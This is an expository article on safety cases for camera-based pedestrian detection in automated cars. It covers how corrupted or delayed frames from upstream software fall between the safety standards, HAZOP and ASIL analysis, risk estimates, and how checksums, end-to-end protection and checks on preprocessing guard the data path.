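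Researchers also choose the severity of each fault by hand, and changing it can make almost any fault look harmless or disastrous, as with the overwritten neurons. For a row-length mismatch or a swapped colour order, the code determines the exact change, so an experiment could reproduce the fault without guessing its strength. For a delay, engineers would need to measure how late frames arrive on a busy computer.

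None of these experiments measures how often the faults occur in use. A fault with a 50% collision rate could pose a large or negligible risk, depending on how many journeys have that fault. Ceccarelli and Secci had planned to rate the risk of each camera failure, as engineers normally do in this type of analysis, but they lacked the reference data to do it credibly.

The simulated drivers were also far too unsafe for real roads even without injected faults. If Ceccarelli and Secci's clean runs were of average length, the agent had 4 collisions in about four and a half hours of driving. With 150 runs, researchers can notice a fault that causes dozens of collisions, but they would miss one that adds a single collision per thousand runs, because it would add only 0.15 expected collisions to the 4.

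## How a safety case treats corrupted inputs

Engineers can use fault injection to test what a corrupted input does to a vehicle. In a safety case, they also have to argue that such inputs are rare enough, or that the vehicle can handle them. Car makers divide this work among functional safety, safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and security, and a fault in upstream software can be overlooked in all three.

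### Who is responsible for a wrong picture

Functional safety under ISO 26262 covers faulty software, but not a network that misses a pedestrian while all the software works as designed. Willers and colleagues explain that this problem belongs to the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards caused by the limits of a system that is not malfunctioning. The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022), excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers, as well as cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434.

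| Cause | Discipline |
|---|---|
| A bug in the decoder swaps red and blue | Functional safety |
| Low sun dazzles the camera | SOTIF |
| An intruder alters frames on the camera link | Security |
| An attacker's file triggers a bug in the decoder | Functional safety and security |
| Two correct resizing libraries produce slightly different pixels | Unclear, but closest to SOTIF |

In principle, then, most corrupted inputs belong to functional safety. But the engineer who reviews the decoder may not know which changes to an image would mislead the network, and the engineer who studies the network usually assumes that its input is correct. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) lists fourteen safety concerns about neural networks, including poor labels and overconfidence, and limits its scope to the SOTIF "of an otherwise fault-free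 system". That limit is sensible for a paper about networks, but a team that used this list as its only checklist would not check for torn or stale frames.

One of the fourteen concerns, "domain mismatch", comes close to covering corrupted inputs. Abrecht and colleagues use the term for a difference between the development data and the data in operation, and they mention different normalisation as a possible source. If the preprocessing code violates its specification when it normalises an image, the code malfunctions and ISO 26262 applies. If the specification omits which normalisation the network needs, the same wrong numbers reach the network without any malfunction.

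Security overlaps with functional safety too. Stevens and colleagues argue that malicious inputs allow more powerful attacks when they exploit bugs in machine-learning software than when they target a correctly working algorithm. A bug report from the security team may therefore also describe a safety hazard. But safety cases often leave security out. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the neural network in a pedestrian emergency brake. It does not discuss security, because SOTIF excludes attacks. The brake runs in a simulator, so its test results can't reveal faults in a real car's camera driver or data link.

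### What the standards require of input data

A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and is meant for use alongside the other two safety standards. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), the trained network falls under ISO/PAS 8800, but a preprocessing component that doesn't itself use AI falls under ISO 26262, even if it is part of the AI system.

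According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving an AI system's safety requirements partly from a definition of its input space. Developers could record in this definition that the network needs channels in red-green-blue order, values from −1 to 1 and frames less than 100 ms old. But the programmers whose decoder has to meet these conditions work under ISO 26262. Unless somebody passes the conditions on, the programmers will test the decoder against a specification that doesn't include them.

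ISO 26262 also lists typical sensor failures. Skoglund and colleagues take four from its part on hardware (a signal out of range, a constant offset, a signal stuck at a plausible value, and oscillation) and apply them to a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. The list suits a sensor that delivers one number at a time. For a camera, a stuck signal would correspond to a frozen picture and an offset to a change in brightness, but none of the four describes swapped colours or a wrong row length.

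ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI systems in general. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists the 2024 edition as published. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) say in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that TR 5469 defines six properties for camera perception in cars: specifiability, generalisation, domain shift, robustness, diversity and confidence. A changed decoder might count as a domain shift, but the integrity of the data on its way to the network isn't one of the six.

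The standards also don't settle how much risk the data path may contribute. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates and assigned them to the AI component, and that this has not been done for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A project team therefore has to decide how to divide the permitted risk between the network and the software that feeds it.

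### From a hazard to the camera channel

One example is an automated car with a front camera, a network that detects pedestrians, and an emergency brake. Nobody in the car is watching the road. Engineers begin with what the car could do wrong. It could fail to brake for a pedestrian, brake too late, or brake hard when the road ahead is clear, so that the car behind runs into it.

Engineers can use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method the chemical industry developed in the 1970s, to connect these hazards to the data channel. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) explains that a team combines guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" with the quantities in a process. For example, the team combines "reverse" with "flow" to ask what happens if the product flows backwards through a pipe. Useful guide words for a camera channel are "no", "late", "repeated"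 and "altered".

The effect on the vehicle depends on speed and distance. Suppose the car travels at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, when a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead. Detection and brake build-up normally take 0.3 s, and the car then slows by 8 m/s every second. It needs

14 × 0.3 + 14² / (2 × 8) = 4.2 + 12.25 = 16.45 m

to stop, which leaves 3.55 m to spare. At 14 m/s, an extra delay of about 0.25 s uses up the whole margin. The table traces one deviation for each guide word.

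| Guide word | Deviation in the channel | Effect on the vehicle | Requirement on upstream software |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Frames stop arriving | The brake software learns of no new pedestrians, and the car doesn't brake | Report a missing frame within 100 ms |
| Late | Each frame waits an extra 0.5 s in a queue | The car hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h | Report any frame that is more than 100 ms old |
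| Repeated | The driver hands over the same frame for 1 s, starting just before the pedestrian steps out | The car hits the pedestrian at about 47 km/h | Never present an old frame as a new one |
| Altered | A decoder bug changes the picture | The network misses the pedestrian, or detects one on an empty road and the car brakes hard | Deliver the colour order, value range and layout that the network's developers used in testing |

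Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, did a similar analysis of an underwater robot that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. When they applied the guide word "no" to the flow of data from camera to classifier, they identified an erratic trajectory as a possible result. Their countermeasures include a second, sound-based guidance system and a check for blank images. For corrupted sensor data, they suggest a reliable camera that is robust to its environment, at least in the published extract of their table. Such a camera would help against dirt and poor light, but not against a decoder that corrupts its images.

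The example supports the objection in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* that the method's results depend heavily on the analyst's ability, and that no systematic procedure exists for adapting the guide words to a new field. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) adds that the standard list has no guide words for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle. The objection is weaker for a data channel than for driving as a whole, because communication standards already list the ways messages go wrong. It still applies to "altered", which covers everything from a change of one grey level to a completely different picture. A team has to divide this guide word further, for instance into wrong colours, wrong geometry and images that combine parts of two frames, and may overlook a category.

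*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes how a network's own error can combine with an error in its input. The output is hazardous if the total error exceeds a safety threshold. Suppose a car can still brake in time if its software overestimates a pedestrian's distance by up to 3 m. If the network overestimates it by 2 m, the output is wrong but safe. If a preprocessing fault adds another 2 m, the total error of 4 m is hazardous, although neither error would have been hazardous alone. The paper mentions preprocessing errors and adversarial perturbations together here because either can push an otherwise safe output over the threshold.

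They also distinguish hazardous outputs that are wrong from those that are accurate. In their example of an accurate but hazardous output, a network correctly locates lane markings that road workers have replaced, and the car follows the wrong lane. Similarly, when a network locates a pedestrian in a stale frame, its output is accurate if engineers compare it with the picture, but the pedestrian has since moved. A safety case should therefore compare the output with the road at the moment of braking.

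### Integrity levels and freedom from interference

ISO 26262 grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Engineers rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that people can hardly prevent the harm. The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

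Failing to brake for a pedestrian in a city can be fatal (3), the situation is common (4), and nobody in the automated car can intervene (3), so the total is 10 and the level is D. If an attentive driver could easily brake, the controllability rating might be 1 and the level B. The same decoder can therefore need much stricter development in a driverless car than in a driver-assistance system.

A safety requirement normally inherits the level of its hazard, so to meet the requirements in the last column of the guide-word table, the maker would have to develop the camera driver, the decoder and the preprocessing code to level D as well. That is expensive, and the computer will usually also run programs that have no safety function, such as a logger. Part 9 of ISO 26262, which covers safety-oriented analyses (ISO, 2018), addresses this with rules for dividing a requirement between elements,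 letting elements of different levels coexist, and analysing failures that depend on each other.

If the logger is only QM software, the safety case has to show freedom from interference between it and the safety-related software. *Freedom from Interference* (2021), from the software tool maker TASKING, distinguishes interference through timing and execution, memory, and the exchange of information. A logger might take too much processor time, write into a frame buffer, or fill a shared network link so that camera messages arrive late. *Freedom from Interference*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes the dependent failure analysis that ISO 26262 requires for such cases. Engineers examine whether a failure in any QM part of the design could spread to a part with an integrity level. Analog Devices admits that this takes a lot of resources.

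Freedom from interference stops bugs in the logger from corrupting the data, but not bugs in the decoder. The decoder is supposed to change the data, so memory isolation can't stop it from changing the data incorrectly. For decoder bugs, the safety case depends on the quality of the decoder, checks of its output, or the network's tolerance of errors.

### Analysing hazards and threats together

An accident and an attack can deliver the same wrong input, so it makes sense to analyse them together. Pavlitska and colleagues propose a joint procedure for networks in cars, in which the safety and security teams start from a common definition of the system. The safety team then identifies hazards and rates their severity, exposure and controllability, while the security team identifies threats and rates their impact and how feasible an attack would be. The teams then compare the resulting safety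 and security goals.

The hazard and threat analyses rate delay differently. In the hazard analysis, a delayed response from the perception system stops the car from braking or steering in time, and the driver cannot intervene quickly enough. In the threat analysis, late outputs have a medium impact but are hard for an attacker to cause, so the risk is low and the proposal is to accept it and monitor the system. Both ratings can be right, because a busy processor can delay the data without any attacker. A manufacturer that read only the threat analysis could accept a delay that the hazard analysis treats as dangerous.

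The procedure still leaves out most upstream software. Pavlitska and colleagues define the system as a perception module whose inputs are camera images, so the software that produces those images lies outside it. They identify six assets that need protection but set three aside, including the runtime environment and the configuration and calibration data, because the limitations of neural networks do not directly affect them. A torn frame comes from the runtime environment, and a swapped camera stream may come from a configuration file. Engineers could use the same procedure for corrupted inputs if they extended the system boundary back to the image sensor and asked, for every threat, whether a fault could have the same effect. They would also need better evidence for the ratings, which Pavlitska and colleagues say they based on their own judgement rather than incident data.

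### A short safety argument

Engineers often write a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) explains briefly. They put the main claim at the top and use a stated strategy to divide it into smaller claims, until evidence can support each one directly. The diagram also records the context and assumptions.

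For the emergency brake, the top claim could be that corrupted inputs cause a dangerous event at most once in ten million hours of driving. The context would be one software release, one model of camera and city streets. The strategy is to follow the chain from a corruption to harm and show that each step is rare enough, which gives five smaller claims. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes Assurance 2.0, a newer method that adds "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, to the argument. The last column of the table gives one defeater for each claim.

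| Claim | Evidence | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| A. The analysis covers every relevant way of corrupting the input | Guide-word records, fault lists from standards, incident reports | Nobody thought of some deviation |
| B. Upstream software corrupts the input at most once in 1,000 hours | Development records, tests, analysis of interference | The tests did not include the conditions that trigger a bug |
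| C. Checks detect at least 99% of corruptions, and the car then reacts safely | Fault injection into the data path | The injected faults were easier to detect than real ones |
| D. At most 10% of undetected corruptions lead to a dangerous output | Fault injection into images, with a simulated car | The injected faults differ from those that escape detection |
| E. The output matters for safety at most 10% of the time | Traffic recordings | Corruptions are more common in busy traffic |

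Claim D is the weakest because its trials have to be a fair sample of the corruptions that escape detection in real use, and nobody has such a sample. If engineers knew those corruptions well enough to sample them, they would add checks for them. With a fair sample, 29 trials without a dangerous output would be enough to support the 10% limit at 95% confidence (0.9²⁹ is 0.047). Claim A can never be certain either, but every safety case has that problem.

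The network's measured accuracy can't support claim D. Zhao and colleagues use the probability of failure on demand, which for a classifier is

pfd = sum of O(x) over all inputs x that the network classifies wrongly

where O(x) is the probability that input x occurs in operation. If the test images all came through correct software, the estimate in effect gives corrupted inputs a probability of zero.

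Smith and colleagues' published argument has a similar weakness. It allows a network to produce a hazardous output if the system masks that output once it crosses the safety threshold, but this assumes that the system can detect the crossing. A monitor that reads the same corrupted image as the network may not detect it.

### An estimate with invented numbers

The limits in claims B to E give a rough estimate of the risk. All the numbers are invented for illustration:

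10⁻³ corruptions an hour × 10⁻² undetected × 0.1 dangerous output × 0.1 exposure = 10⁻⁷ dangerous events an hour

That is one event in ten million hours, which just meets the top claim. In a fleet of ten million cars that each drive an hour a day, that rate would mean one dangerous event every day.

The multiplication contains some optimistic assumptions. It assumes that the car always reacts safely to a detected corruption. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use a formula that doesn't. For each type of fault, they calculate

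P(loss) = P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))]

and then multiply by the severity and add up the results for all types. With 99% detection and 99% successful mitigation, the bracket is 0.02 instead of 0.01, which doubles the estimate to 2 × 10⁻⁷. (The exact probability that at least one of the two steps fails is 0.0199 if they are independent.)

The estimate also assumes that corruption and exposure are independent. A torn frame may appear only when the computer is tracking many objects, which is also when pedestrians are likely to be nearby. If exposure during a corruption is 1 rather than 0.1, the estimate rises to 10⁻⁶. A lasting corruption has a similar effect, because a red-blue swap that continues for the whole journey will still be present when a pedestrian steps out, whereas a single bad frame will probably pass while the road is clear.

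A 99% detection rate can also obscure a type of corruption that is never detected. Suppose 99 out of 100 corruptions are bytes that change on the data link, and a checksum catches all of them. The other is a colour swap inside the decoder, which the checksum never catches. The overall detection rate is still 99%, as claimed, but a better checksum would not reduce the risk.

### Why a systematic fault has no reliable rate

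Geissler and colleagues studied random bit flips, and they state that their safety case depends on knowing the chance of a flip. Engineers can measure that chance for a given chip. But if the cause is a bug, the figure of 10⁻³ corruptions an hour is the rate at which the conditions that trigger the bug occur. That rate can jump from almost zero to every frame when the manufacturer fits a new camera.

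An engineer might be 99.9% sure that a release contains no bug that corrupts every journey. The remaining 10⁻³ is the engineer's doubt about a single release, which has the bug either in every car or in none, so it should not simply be multiplied by the other probabilities in the safety case. Zhao and colleagues make a related distinction between uncertainty in the world and uncertainty in an assessor's beliefs about it. They acknowledge that experts disagree about whether to use failure probabilities for conventional software at all, but they consider them useful for machine learning.

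They propose conservative Bayesian inference as a way of handling such beliefs. Assessors state only what they can justify, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose they are 90% confident that the software has no fault of a certain kind, and that any fault would cause a failure with an unknown probability p in each hour. After n hours without a failure, the expected probability of failure in the next hour is

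0.1 × p(1 − p)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ)

A very small p adds little to the expected failure rate, and a large p would already have caused a failure. The worst value lies in between, at about 1/n after n hours without a failure, and gives an expected rate of about 0.04/n failures an hour. After a million hours without a failure, even this pessimistic assessor would expect only 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures an hour.

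This result is less useful for corrupted inputs than it looks. The calculation assumes that each hour is an independent trial under constant conditions, so a new decoder or camera would require a new count. It also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure, but a million hours without an accident may include many undetected corruptions. To find them, engineers would have to record the frames at both ends of the data path and compare them later, which is feasible in test cars but hardly feasible in a whole fleet.

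### Assuming that the network always fails

Claim D can be avoided altogether. Engineers can assume that every undetected corruption makes the network give a dangerous output, which replaces the factor of 0.1 with 1:

10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ dangerous events an hour

The estimate is ten times as high, but it no longer depends on how the network responds to faults nobody has seen. The manufacturer can retrain the network without repeating the fault injection behind claim D. The manufacturer also doesn't have to establish how often accidental corruptions act like attacks, because the safety case already makes the worst-case assumption about them.

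A worst-case assumption has to cover both missed pedestrians and false detections. A missed pedestrian matters only if somebody is in the car's path, say 10% of the time, so a factor of 0.1 assumes that the network only misses people. A false detection matters if another car is following closely, which might be true another 20% of the time. If the network always outputs whichever wrong answer is more harmful at that moment, the exposure is 0.3 and the estimate becomes 3 × 10⁻⁶.

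Under this assumption, the safety case depends entirely on the integrity of the data. To get back to 10⁻⁷ with an exposure of 0.1, the rate of undetected corruptions has to fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ an hour. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three million hours without an undetected corruption, or 125 days of non-stop driving with a thousand cars. Any change to the upstream software could require another three million hours of testing.

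Critics of the assumption can fairly object that manufacturers cannot achieve this with the general-purpose operating systems and libraries that camera software often includes. Taken literally, the assumption is impossible to satisfy, because any difference from the correct input counts as a corruption. A decoder that rounds a few pixels to the wrong grey level in every frame would count as failing 30 times a second, although the network's results would almost certainly be the same.

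A workable version needs a tolerance. For example, engineers could permit rounding errors of one grey level, test the network under those errors, and assume failure for anything larger. This brings back claim D, but only for a narrow class of changes that they can describe exactly and reproduce with the actual decoder. The tests would have to use that decoder's errors rather than random noise of the same size. The limit for delays is easier to justify because it follows from the braking distance. At 14 m/s with 20 m to stop, it is about a quarter of a second.

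A simple monitor without AI that can override the network's output can also reduce the safety requirements on the data path. Skoglund and colleagues point out that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component, or that component keeps some of the safety requirements. In the emergency brake, the monitor would have to detect a pedestrian the network missed without relying on the corrupted image.

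## Protecting the data path

Engineers can keep many corrupted frames from reaching the network, but each protection stops only certain faults.

| Protection | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum on the frame | Changed bytes, incomplete copies, torn frames | Errors made before the sender calculates the checksum; intact frames that are old or from the wrong camera |
| Counter | Lost, repeated and reordered frames | A steady delay |
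| Source identifier | Frames from another camera or program | Two cameras whose identifiers somebody has swapped |
| Timestamp | Late frames | A wrong clock; a program that overwrites the acquisition time |
| Memory isolation | Stray writes by other programs | Wrong writes by a program that has permission |
| Qualified preprocessing code | Many bugs, before release | Wrong or missing requirements |
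| Second implementation | Bugs in only one of the two programs | Mistakes in the shared specification; a bad source frame |
| Known test images | Lasting errors in colour, scale or geometry | Brief faults; faults that only certain images trigger |
| Comparison with the training pipeline | Differences from what the network learned on | Faults on a busy computer; changes after release |

### End-to-end protection

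With end-to-end protection, the original sender adds checks to each frame and the final receiver verifies them, so engineers don't have to trust the drivers, buffers and networks in between. For a camera frame, the steps are:

1. The sender writes a header with the frame's length, a counter value, the camera's identifier and the acquisition time.
2. It calculates a checksum over the header and the pixels, attaches it, and sends the frame. It then adds one to the counter.
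3. The receiver copies the frame into memory that no other program can write to, and recalculates the checksum from the copy.
4. It compares the identifier with the camera it expects, the counter with that of the last accepted frame, and the acquisition time with its own clock.
5. If anything disagrees, it rejects the frame and reports the error to the software that depends on it.

Without the copy in step 3, the receiver would verify the checksum in a shared buffer. The driver could then overwrite the buffer after the check but before the preprocessing, and a torn frame would get through.

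AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) defines a similar procedure for messages in cars, with several variants called profiles. AUTOSAR considers it adequate for requirements up to ASIL D, but developers must show that the profile they choose detects enough errors in their own system. The protocol only detects errors, so the receiving program has to handle them.

AUTOSAR's mechanisms don't include a timestamp and use the counter to detect delay. The counter can miss a steady delay, such as the 200 ms wait in the overloaded queue. That queue loses one frame in six, so the counter jumps by two once in every five delivered frames, and a receiver that tolerates a single lost frame accepts them all. A timestamp reveals the delay, but if the two clocks may differ by 10 ms, a receiver with an age limit of 100 ms must reject any frame that appears older than 90 ms.

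An uncompressed 1920 × 1080 colour frame takes about 6.2 MB, but the longest message AUTOSAR suggests for any profile is 4 MB. It limits the length because a given checksum is certain to catch fewer flipped bits as the message gets longer. Developers can exceed the limit if they justify it with an analysis, or they can split the frame into two protected messages. If they split it, the receiver must check that both halves have the same frame number, or it could build a torn frame from two valid messages.

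The MIPI Alliance, an industry group that standardises camera and display interfaces, has protections designed for images. Its *MIPI CSE* lists a checksum, a frame counter and timeout monitoring, but no timestamp, and gives ASIL B to D as the range of safety goals the protections support. The current version, 2.0, dates from April 2024, and the alliance's *MIPI CSI-2 Version History Table* (2026) shows no later one.

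The commands the computer sends to the camera need protection too. If a command to change the pixel format gets lost, the driver reads the frames as if they were in the new format, although the sensor is still sending the old one. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Data Streams* describes a checksum and a message counter for these commands.

An ordinary checksum doesn't protect against an intruder, who can change a frame and calculate a new checksum. Version 2.0 therefore adds integrity codes based on encryption. A December 2025 specification does the same for camera commands, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Security* says the initial focus is the wired connection between image sensors and the computers that process their data. Preprocessing on those computers happens after the data leaves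 this protected connection.

### What a checksum can and cannot detect

The usual checksum is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the data as a string of bits, divides it by a fixed bit pattern called the generator, using arithmetic without carries, and transmits the remainder with the data. With the short generator 1011, for example, the sender appends three zeros to the data 1101, divides, and gets the remainder 001, so it transmits 1101001. The receiver divides these seven bits by 1011 and accepts them if the remainder is zero.

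A corruption gets through only if the flipped bits themselves form a multiple of the generator. In seven bits that is true of one pattern in 8, or 2⁻³ (counting the pattern with no flips). For a 32-bit CRC and random corruption, the probability is about 2⁻³², or one in 4.3 billion. Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames a second and the channel corrupts one frame in 10,000:

30 × 3,600 = 108,000 frames an hour

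108,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 10.8 corrupted frames an hour

10.8 × 2⁻³² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ undetected corrupted frames an hour

The channel lets through one undetected corruption in about 400 million hours. The limit in the worst-case argument for the emergency brake was 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is 400 times that rate. An 8-bit CRC on the same channel would miss a corrupted frame about once a day.

One corrupted frame in 10,000 is a pessimistic assumption for a good cable. Thanigasalam (2025) gives a figure of one error over a vehicle's lifespan for A-PHY, MIPI's long-distance camera link. Software is a more likely source of corruption, and the figure of 2⁻³² applies differently to its errors. If a bug always flips the same bits, the receiver accepts every corrupted frame when those bits form a multiple of the CRC's generator polynomial, and rejects every one when they don't. The probability of 2⁻³² then applies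 once to the bug, rather than separately to each frame.

A good 32-bit CRC catches every error that lies within 32 consecutive bits, while it misses random corruption with a probability of about 2⁻³². But a buffer that the driver never filled may contain only zeros, including in the checksum field. If the CRC calculation starts from zero, this buffer passes the check, because the correct checksum for all-zero data is also zero. Designers prevent this by starting the calculation from a nonzero value.

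AUTOSAR requires a different CRC from the one the network hardware already uses. If both used the same generator polynomial, an error that is a multiple of that polynomial would tend to pass both checks.

Corruptions also come in clusters. If a damaged connector corrupts every frame, the rate of undetected corruptions rises 10,000-fold, to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. AUTOSAR warns that the data following the first CRC error may contain a significant number of undetected corruptions, and tells developers to limit how many CRC errors a receiver tolerates.

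A checksum can't reveal an error that was already in the data when the sender calculated the checksum. If a bug in the camera's image processor spoils one frame every 1,000 hours, all the spoiled frames arrive with valid checksums, at 400,000 times the rate in the calculation. Medical scanners can have the same problem. The software upgrade on the Scottish mammography machines changed the AI's results, and hash codes (a kind of checksum) on the stored images would all have matched. This weakens an argument that Bram van Ginneken, a professor of medical image analysis, made to Communications of the ACM. He considered adversarial attacks on medical scans a serious problem only if they took place in the scanner itself, because hospitals then protect the stored images, for instance with hash codes. He thought attacks in the scanner were unlikely, but it is a likely place for accidental errors.

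### Preprocessing changes the data on purpose

The main gap in end-to-end protection is that a checksum flags every change as an error, but decoding and preprocessing have to change almost every byte. In the camera example, they turn 6.2 million bytes into 1.2 million real numbers. The camera can't supply a checksum for those numbers unless it runs the same preprocessing itself. The preprocessing code can calculate a new checksum to protect its output on the way to the network, but that checksum will be valid even if the code has swapped red and blue.

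Compression creates a similar gap. Most video compression discards detail, so a checksum on the original pixels would not match after decoding. The sender has to calculate the checksum on the compressed bytes, so it can't detect errors introduced by the encoder or decoder.

A new checksum can hide an error that an earlier check found. AUTOSAR has a "forward" function for programs that receive protected data, convert it and send it on. It creates a new header but reproduces any error status from the incoming data. A decoder needs the same behaviour, or a frame that failed its check will look valid when it leaves the decoder.

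### Checking the preprocessing

Manufacturers can develop the preprocessing code to the integrity level the hazard requires. *Ten Principles for Building Safe Embedded Software Systems*, by BlackBerry QNX, which sells operating systems for such systems, allows off-the-shelf software if it comes with enough evidence, such as fault histories and records of use. Collecting this evidence for a large image library may be harder than writing a small replacement that does only what one network needs.

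Some of that code is simple enough to test almost completely. Each normalised value depends on one byte and its colour channel, so 3 × 256 = 768 tests cover every case. If a resizing routine computes each output pixel as a fixed weighted sum of input pixels, one test image per input pixel, with only that pixel white, will reveal all the weights. For greyscale frames of 1920 × 1080, that takes 2,073,600 images, or less than six hours at 10 ms each. But these tests can't detect a mistake in the specification.

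Correct code also needs memory isolation. A processor's memory management unit checks each memory access against a list of permissions. If a logging program has no permission to write to the frame buffer, a stray write there stops the logger and leaves the image unchanged. Devices that write to memory directly, such as network cards, need a similar unit. Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath several operating systems and isolates them from one another. Linux and the neural networks run in one compartment, and sensing, actuation and other safety-critical tasks run in the other. The hypervisor also divides the processor's cache and reserves memory bandwidth, so that heavy use by Linux is less likely to slow the safety-critical tasks.

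A second program can catch a decoder's mistakes during operation by repeating the work and comparing the results. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out that the JPEG standard doesn't require decoders to agree bit for bit, so the comparison needs a tolerance. *SysNoise* attributes some of the differences between decoders to small inaccuracies in functions such as the cosine. A tolerance of two grey levels might cover these, but not the differences caused by another interpolation rule, so both programs have to use the same rule.

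The second program doesn't have to check every pixel. If a preprocessing bug corrupts 1% of the pixels and the checker recalculates 500 at random, it misses the bug in a given frame with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. A block of 21 × 21 wrong pixels covers only about 0.1% of a 640 × 640 array, so the same 500 samples would miss it 58% of the time. Detecting it 99% of the time would take about 4,300 samples, or about 1% of the array. Sampling saves work for resizing and normalisation, but less so for decoding, because a predicted video frame depends on earlier ones and the checker usually has to decode them in full.

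BlackBerry QNX says replication and diversity are less suitable for software than for hardware, but valuable if developers use them carefully. Two separate teams can misread the same ambiguous sentence, so they also need separate specifications. For example, one team could work from the training code and the other from the written requirements.

A known test image lets a checksum verify the result of preprocessing, which it can't do for live images. The software sends the stored image through the live pipeline and compares the resulting array with the correct one, which the developers calculated in advance. The image should have a full range from black to white, some thin lines, and a different colour in each corner so that the test can detect swapped colours and mirroring.

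How often to send a test image depends on how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous. AUTOSAR advises running its own checks at least once within that time. The emergency brake at 14 m/s had about a quarter of a second to spare, so under that rule it would need four test images a second, or 13% of the frames at 30 frames a second. Sending one every ten seconds uses only 0.3% of the frames, but the car can travel 140 m between test images. Test images are therefore most useful when the car starts, to catch lasting faults such as a wrong setting after an update.

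A test image also has to go through the same processing stages as a real one. On the circuit board whose contrast-stretching stage improved camera images, photographs from a PC bypassed that stage, so a test image sent from the PC would not have tested it. The software must also prevent test images from triggering the brakes, because if it processes a stored picture of a pedestrian as a live camera frame, the protection itself introduces a false input.

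### Comparison with the training pipeline before release

Before release, developers can run the same images through the deployed pipeline and the training pipeline and compare the results. The ML-EXray software by Qiu and colleagues automates this. It records the output of the preprocessing steps and the network's layers on the device, then replays the same data through a reference pipeline. If accuracy has dropped, it compares the two sets of outputs layer by layer to find where they diverge. Developers can add tests for particular mistakes. For example, the test for channel order swaps red and blue in the device's output and checks whether it then matches the reference.

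Using ML-EXray takes fewer than 15 lines of code, and correcting the problems it found improved accuracy by up to 30%. That figure includes faults inside converted networks as well as preprocessing bugs. Recording adds up to 3 ms per frame, but the comparison with a reference can run later on another computer. Finding a correct reference is harder, because a model may go through several versions between training and deployment.

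Disagreement between networks may be another warning sign. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, the standard deviation of the mean error across five trained models was 0.57 mm when the software letterboxed the images and 12.03 mm when it squashed them. A developer who trains several networks could look for such a spread without knowing the true measurements, but this would not reveal a fault that causes the same error in all of them.

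Replaying stored images tests only the software that comes after the point where they were stored. Old mammograms from Grampian would have given the same AI scores before and after the machines' upgrade. To detect the change, the hospital would have needed new images from the upgraded machines, perhaps of a standard test object.

### Cost, delay and general-purpose software

The extra header is tiny compared with a frame, so the protection mainly adds computation and delay. If a processor core calculates a CRC at a billion bytes a second, one colour frame takes about 6 ms. Eight cameras would need 50 ms of work every 33 ms, which is more than one core can do. Dedicated hardware can calculate the CRC as the bytes pass through. A receiver can't verify a checksum on the whole frame until the last byte arrives. One of MIPI Alliance's two formats can add its checks to each packet, so the receiver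 can verify part of a frame before the rest arrives.

End-to-end protection saves money on the software between the two ends. AUTOSAR puts all its checks in its own protection code, partly to avoid placing safety requirements on the communication software underneath. A manufacturer can likewise use an ordinary network driver, as long as the checks at both ends run in software it can trust. If the receiver's check runs on an ordinary Linux system, another fault can corrupt the frame after the check.

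Suppliers have made progress in certifying Linux itself. exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (January 2025) reported that a group of subsystems in Red Hat's vehicle operating system had passed certification for mixed criticality, which means running safety-related and other programs together. In May, Red Hat announced that the operating system had been certified to ASIL B. Elektrobit's *Linux in automotive* reports that the inspection company TÜV Nord positively assessed Elektrobit's own Linux product, also up to ASIL B. Elektrobit planned a webinar for July 2026 to compare partitioning, wrappers, certification and supervision as strategies for Linux safety, so the industry had evidently not settled on one.

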